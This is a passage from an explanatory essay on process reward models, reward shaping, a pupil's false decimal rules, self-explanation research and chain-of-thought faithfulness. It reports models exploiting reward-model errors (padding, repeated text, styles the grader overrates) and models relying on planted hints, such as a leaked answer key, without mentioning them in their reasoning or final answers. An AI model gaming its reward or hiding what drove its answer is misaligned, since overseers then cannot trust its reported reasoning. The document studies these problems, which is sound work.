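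This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, give the general formula. When a learner in situation s takes an action that leads to situation s′, its new reward is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward, which may come only at the end of the task. The potential, Φ, is a number the designer assigns to each situation, such as the chance of success from there. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the original.

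With γ at 1, it is easy to see why. Each potential in the middle of a solution is added once and subtracted once, so the total is

(total of the original rewards) + Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Every attempt at a problem starts from the same point. If the designer also gives every finished solution the same potential, such as zero, the extra terms change every attempt's total by the same amount, so they can't affect which attempt is best. In the fence example, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The potential equals the chance of success while the solution is in progress and becomes zero when it ends.

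### When the estimated chance is wrong

Developers can only estimate a model's chance of success at each step. If they check the final answer, even a bad estimate leaves the total reward unchanged. Suppose a PRM puts the chance after "5 posts" at 90% instead of 10%. That line earns +20 instead of −60. But the answer is still wrong, so the later lines together lose 90 points, and the total remains −60.

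The individual rewards are now misleading, because the wrong line gets a positive reward and the lines after it get negative ones. Many training algorithms avoid this by crediting each step with its own reward plus those of all later steps. Line 2 then gets −70 whatever score the PRM gave it. An algorithm that uses only the step's own reward would encourage the mistake.

If the PRM also scores the finished solution, the protection disappears. The total reward is then the PRM's last estimate minus its first. Suppose it gives a confident wrong solution a 95% chance of being right and a plainly written correct one 85%. If both started at 60%, the wrong solution gets 35 points and the correct one gets 25. Splitting steps still doesn't raise the total, but writing whatever the PRM overrates does.

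Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run in effect used a progress reward, although they didn't describe it that way. The reward was the PRM's estimate of success at the last step. This differs from the sum of the estimated progress only by the starting estimate, which is the same for every attempt at a problem and so makes no difference in GRPO. Rewarding progress can't fix a reward that never depends on the correct answer.

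### A PRM trained on steps and outcomes together

Zhang, Shan and colleagues tried to make the estimate itself more reliable. Their method, conditional reward modelling, trains a PRM to predict h, the chance that a solution goes wrong at a given step if all the earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is

ln(1 − h)

The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the PRM's estimated chance that the whole solution is right. A step with an estimated 5% chance of being wrong earns about −0.05, and one with a 90% chance earns about −2.3. No step can earn more than zero, so adding steps can't raise the total.

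The arithmetic is the same as in Lightman and colleagues' product of step probabilities, but the training differs. The PRM learns from whether each solution's final answer is right as well as from where the first mistake is, so it learns to give a low total to solutions that fail. When choosing among 128 solutions to each problem, the PRM picked a right answer 56.6% of the time if trained with all the first-mistake labels and 38.2% of the time if trained without them.

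The researchers then used several rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. These are its average scores:

| Reward | Without checking answers | With answers checked as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not tested |
| PURE, based on the lowest step score | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Right answers only | not applicable | 43.7% |

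With the ordinary PRM, the reward climbed while accuracy fell, and the model filled its solutions with repeated text. Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw no such collapse with the conditional reward model, which did better than rewarding only right answers, even though it checked no answers during training. About two-thirds of that lead comes from the two AIME sets, where the lead is six problems out of 60.

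The shaping guarantee doesn't explain this success, because without checked answers the model is still trained to raise the PRM's final estimate. The PRM seems to have been accurate enough for this much training, but a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit its mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues recommend that developers stress-test a PRM by training a policy against it before relying on it.

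### Using step scores only when answers don't help

*VeriGate* relies first on checked answers. If a group contains both right and wrong attempts, the method doesn't use the PRM and works exactly like ordinary GRPO. It uses step scores only when every attempt is wrong, because ordinary GRPO would then provide no training signal. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every attempt wrong on 46% of the MATH training problems.

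Comparing versions with and without this rule shows how much it matters. The figures are averages over six problem sets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 24.8% after ordinary GRPO that rewarded right answers.

| Step scores | Used on every problem | Used only when every attempt is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one score for the solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Credited to individual steps, as in *VeriGate* | 21.7% | 27.8% |

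Limiting when the PRM applies made the most difference. With that limit, even the crude product, which had ruined the model when used everywhere, worked slightly better than rewarding right answers alone.

The evidence that step scores improve on checking answers alone is weaker. *VeriGate* reports an average improvement of about 20%, calculated by averaging the relative gains on each problem set. The average gain is 3.0 percentage points, and about 70% of it comes from AMC, a set of competition problems. Dr. GRPO, another method that checks only answers, averaged 26.6%, just over a point behind VeriGate. With the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate's gain over ordinary GRPO was 1.6 points.

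*VeriGate* also argues that its method is harder to exploit because it compares each step's score with the average for the same problem. If the model adopts a style that raises every score equally, the average rises too, and the style gives no advantage. But until all the attempts share the style, those that use it still score higher than those that don't, so training can spread it.

The method might even encourage padding, because it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. If every step scores 0.9, the first step of a four-step solution gets 3.6, while the first step of a ten-step solution gets 9. Restricting the PRM to problems with no correct attempts limits how often this can matter.

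### What PRMs can still contribute

DeepSeek expected this kind of exploitation when it decided against using PRMs for R1, but newer results don't support avoiding them altogether. *ScalePRM* reports a successful run in which the only reward was the PRM's final yes or no, given after it had written out its reasons for judging each step. With strict rules on answer format, the model averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9% for training on an answer key. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, it scored higher on all six sets. Some of the lead may come from the PRM's ability to reject right answers reached through mistakes that cancel out, which an answer key can't do, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

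*ScalePRM* also used the step labels to adjust the credit for each attempt. If an attempt did better than the group's average, only its correct steps got credit, and if it did worse, only its incorrect steps got blame. Accuracy on three of the sets rose from 41.1% to 44.0%. This improvement depended on a penalty to control the number of steps. Without it, the solutions grew so long that the PRM missed most of their mistakes.

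These two methods and conditional reward modelling all worked without checking answers during training, so checking isn't always necessary. But where answers can be checked, checking them gives the clearest protection, and *VeriGate* shows that a PRM can then be useful even if it would be harmful alone.

It is weakest on problems that no attempt solves, because training then depends entirely on the PRM, and *VeriGate* found that PRM scores match correctness less well on harder problems. A second PRM not used in training can help reveal exploitation. On a set of especially hard problems, the model trained on the product of step scores got 0.51 from the PRM used in its training but only 0.03 from another PRM. The *VeriGate* model got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Its higher score from the independent PRM suggests better steps, but both models still solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Two PRMs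 can also make the same errors, especially if they were trained on similar solutions.

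## When the written steps are not the reasoning

Even a grader that never makes a mistake can judge only what a learner has written. Suppose one student works out the fence problem, while another sees a classmate's answer of £42 and writes working that leads to it. Both write that 5 gaps need 6 posts, which cost £42, and both get full marks for every line. The same marks encourage the first student to count posts and the second to copy.

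The second student at least knows what happened, but a learner can also write correct lines by following a false rule and not realize that anything is wrong.

### Benny's rules for decimals

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old who did this for years. Benny's school used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises and tests at their own speed. He had used it since second grade and was progressing much faster than average. His teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

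To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point. For 2/10 he added 2 and 10 to get 12, and wrote 1.2. He turned 5/10 into 1.5 and 429/100 into 5.29. When Erlwanger asked about 4/11 and 11/4, Benny gave 1.5 for both, and it didn't bother him that they were the same.

He had another rule for calculating with decimals. He worked with the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem, and put that many in the answer.

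| Problem | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × .4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | .024 | .024 |
| .3 + .4 | .07 | .7 |
| .44 + .44 | .0088 | .88 |

The rule is correct for multiplication, so a teacher who marked every line of a multiplication exercise would have found nothing wrong. Benny used it just as confidently for addition and subtraction, where it fails. He worked out 7.48 − 7 as 7.41 instead of .48.

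The programme's marking gave him little reason to doubt his rules. An aide compared his answers with a key, and he needed 80% to pass. If he fell short, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The marked work went straight back to him, so his teacher heard about a problem only if he raised it. Pupils could also finish some exercises without understanding them. One began with 6 24/100 = 6.24 as an example, and a pupil could do the rest by copying digits.

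The key also listed only one form of each answer. If it had 1/2, the aide marked 2/4 wrong. Benny knew that the two were equal, so he concluded that his other rejected answers were probably right too. He got 1.0 for 2 + .8 and 2 8/10 for 2 + 8/10, and told Erlwanger that "really they're the same, no matter what the key says". Once he believed that, he no longer took a cross to mean that he had made a mistake.

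IPI marked answers, so Benny's case is mainly a failure of outcome feedback, and a teacher who marked his steps would surely have caught some of his errors sooner. But many of his problems took only one line, and that line didn't show the rule he had used. Erlwanger found the rules by asking Benny how he decided where the decimal point went and giving him more numbers to try.

Correcting Benny's rules was slow. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks, and when he interviewed Benny again five weeks later, Benny could turn 29/10 into 2.9. But he still gave .07 for .3 + .4 and .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and he thought both were right because only the first problem had decimals in it. Measuring things seems to have unsettled him more. He knew that his height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, came to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

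Benny is one boy, and Erlwanger's interviews can't show how many other pupils had rules like his or whether they would have invented them in an ordinary class.

### Asking students to explain their steps

A teacher can get students to write down more of their reasoning by asking for it. Psychologists call this self-explanation, and many think it improves the reasoning as well as revealing it.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues gave 24 eighth-graders a 101-sentence passage about blood circulation. Fourteen explained each sentence aloud after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice. Nobody marked the explanations, though the experimenter asked for clarification when one was vague.

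A textbook leaves a lot for the reader to fill in. One pupil read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides, and explained that it was like a wall, so that the blood doesn't get mixed up. That explanation wasn't in the passage. Some test questions needed similar inferences, such as why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve.

The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points between the tests before and after reading, compared with 22 for those who read twice. On the two harder groups of questions, the pupils who explained gained 22.6 points and those who read twice gained 12.5. But explaining took 2 hours 5 minutes on average, and reading twice took 1 hour 6 minutes, so the extra time could account for some of the difference.

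Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*, controlled for time in the geometry experiment where naming a theorem for each step helped students with problems that lacked necessary information. The experiment dealt with a habit much like Benny's, judging angles by how they look, which often gives the right answer. A student who has to name a theorem can't justify a step that way.

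The benefit can disappear when the comparison group spends the same total time on extra problems. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier studies in which this happened, one by Matthews and Rittle-Johnson and one by McEldoon and colleagues. Neither study gave students feedback on the quality of their explanations.

In their own experiment, 92 adults practised calculus for an hour. After each problem, one group went straight to the next one, another picked an explanation from a menu, and a third wrote an explanation and got feedback on it from a language model.

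| After each problem | Problems completed | Test before | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Choose an explanation | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Write an explanation, with feedback | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The groups' scores after practice didn't differ significantly, so the people who wrote explanations had learned about as much from 17 problems as others did from 59. On problems that couldn't be solved with the information given, their written explanations scored 11.9 points higher than those of the group that explained nothing (p = 0.03). Their multiple-choice answers to the same problems scored 9.3 points higher, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.18). Choosing from a menu had no reliable benefit on any measure.

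So these learners became better at explaining, but perhaps no better at getting the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may reflect understanding that the multiple-choice questions were too crude to detect. Another possibility is that people learned what earned high grades. A language model commented on their explanations during practice, and a language model graded their test explanations on the same four-level scale. Its grades had agreed well with human graders', but that comparison used explanations from an earlier pilot, whose writers may not have had the same coaching.

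The review *Eliciting explanations* (2016) notes a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. Explaining seems most worthwhile when a shortcut gives right answers during practice and the explanation forces the student to give it up. Somebody probably has to check the explanation for that to happen, since a student can explain a false rule well, as Benny did.

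### Hints that models use without mentioning them

A language model's chain of thought looks like an unsolicited explanation of its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't observe that directly, so a common method is to add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which put hints into multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the results. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another part of the study, reinforcement learning led models to rely on hints more, but they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

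Young repeated the main test with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. By that judgment, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

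| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, so there was no text for the model to acknowledge.

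These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. With a second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", the figure for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and then give its own argument, as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

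All the hints pointed to wrong answers. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains a mistake, which process feedback from a perfect grader would catch. Hints that lead to the right answer are a harder case, because the model, like the student who looked at a classmate's paper, can then write a sound argument that played no part in its choice. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

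The choice of text to grade also matters. Reasoning models write their working first and then a shorter answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the working mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its working and in none of its final answers. Young describes this as models suppressing what they know, but a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. Either way, a developer who judges only the final answer would miss much of what is in the working.

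Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without them. One sign is a model answering yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a different, plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments is probably there to support an answer that the model reached for some other reason. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

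### Training on steps from the wrong problem

Faithfulness studies show that written steps can leave something out, but not whether the steps that are written affect the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training models on steps unrelated to the problem.

They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The worked solutions came from A*, a standard search program, which works like this:

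1. It keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from.
2. For each cell, it adds the number of moves from the start, g, to an estimate of the moves still needed, h. The estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls.
3. It explores from the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

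Suppose the goal is at (6, 8), and the program reaches the cell (3, 4) after five moves. Then h is 3 + 4 = 7, the total is 12, and the program prints "create 3 4 c5 c7". A model trained on these records learns to print similar lines and then a path. The lines follow fixed rules, so another program can check each one. The researchers therefore had a step grader that makes no mistakes, which developers of mathematics models lack.

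Models trained on correct search records did much better than models trained only on the finished paths. They may not have learned to search, though, because they often printed an invalid record and then a correct path. The researchers then paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched records did about as well as those trained on the correct ones, and better on kinds of maze they hadn't seen in training.

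Finally, Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with GRPO. The models found more correct paths, but their records didn't consistently become more valid, and sometimes became less valid.

The records helped, but apparently not by describing the maze being solved. Writing them may give a model more computation before it produces a path. Models might also learn something general from another maze's record, such as which cells are next to each other. *Shape of Thought* attributed part of the benefit of flawed solutions to familiar wording, but that can't explain this result, because models trained from scratch have no familiar wording.

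Small models trained only to solve mazes may be a poor guide to models trained on much of the internet, but there is some similar evidence from larger models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment by Bhambri and colleagues with pretrained models from the Llama and Qwen families. They split questions into smaller ones that a program could check, and trained models on correct final answers with either correct or incorrect steps. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. The paper also mentions work by Li and colleagues (not the team behind QuestA), who trained a smaller model on a larger one's solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Errors in the solutions made little difference.

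Rewarding correct steps can therefore succeed completely without improving a model's answers. If a model's path through the maze doesn't depend on its search record, training it to print valid records will make the records valid but leave the paths unchanged. Rewarding the path also did little to improve the record. Something similar may happen in mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues found models that got similar numbers of answers right but made very different numbers of wrong steps. More generally, penalising the content of a model's reasoning can change what the model writes without changing its behaviour.

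Developers can test whether an answer depends on the steps by changing a step. If they change the model's working on the fence to "8 posts" and let the model continue, a model that relies on its working will answer £56. One that answers £42 either corrected the error or didn't use that line. Rewording the line, as Tiwari and colleagues did to test a PRM, can't show this because it leaves the mathematics the same. Young describes such experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short Claude models' reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

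### Problems too hard to solve without writing

A language model's written steps can be part of its reasoning when a calculation is long. The model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another before it writes something. It can probably get from "20 metres" to "6 posts" within that limit, but a calculation with 40 stages, each needing the result of the one before, may exceed it. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Feedback on those steps should have more effect, because a wrong line leads to a wrong answer.

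Some of the evidence fits this view. Lanham and colleagues' results fit the idea that models need their written steps for some tasks and not for others. Young reports that Radhakrishnan and colleagues made reasoning more faithful by having models first split a question into smaller ones. Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can remain very useful for monitoring a model even if it is not fully faithful, since it only has to reveal the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

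The maze experiment is harder to explain. Finding a path across a large maze seems to need written working, and models did worse without any. Yet models trained on working from the wrong maze did about as well as those trained on working from the right one. Perhaps these models needed the extra computation but not a place to store results. If so, a model that fails without written steps may still not use their content when it has them, and a developer would have to change the steps to find out.

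Whether a task requires written steps can also depend on the model. A stronger model may be able to skip steps that a weaker one needs to write out. A later model may therefore solve a problem on which step feedback works well today before it writes the first line.

To test the hopeful view directly, researchers could sort problems by whether a model can solve them without writing out steps, then train it with the same step rewards on each set. If the view is right, the rewards should improve answers mostly on the problems the model can't solve without writing out steps.

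Developers can also force the answer to depend on the steps. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a problem into a short program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. For the fence, the model might write that the number of posts is the length divided by 4, plus 1, and the answer would certainly come from that line. This works only for problems that can be written as a program, and it doesn't show why the model wrote "plus 1". A model that adds one for every fence would write the same line, and would then wrongly put six posts around the pond.
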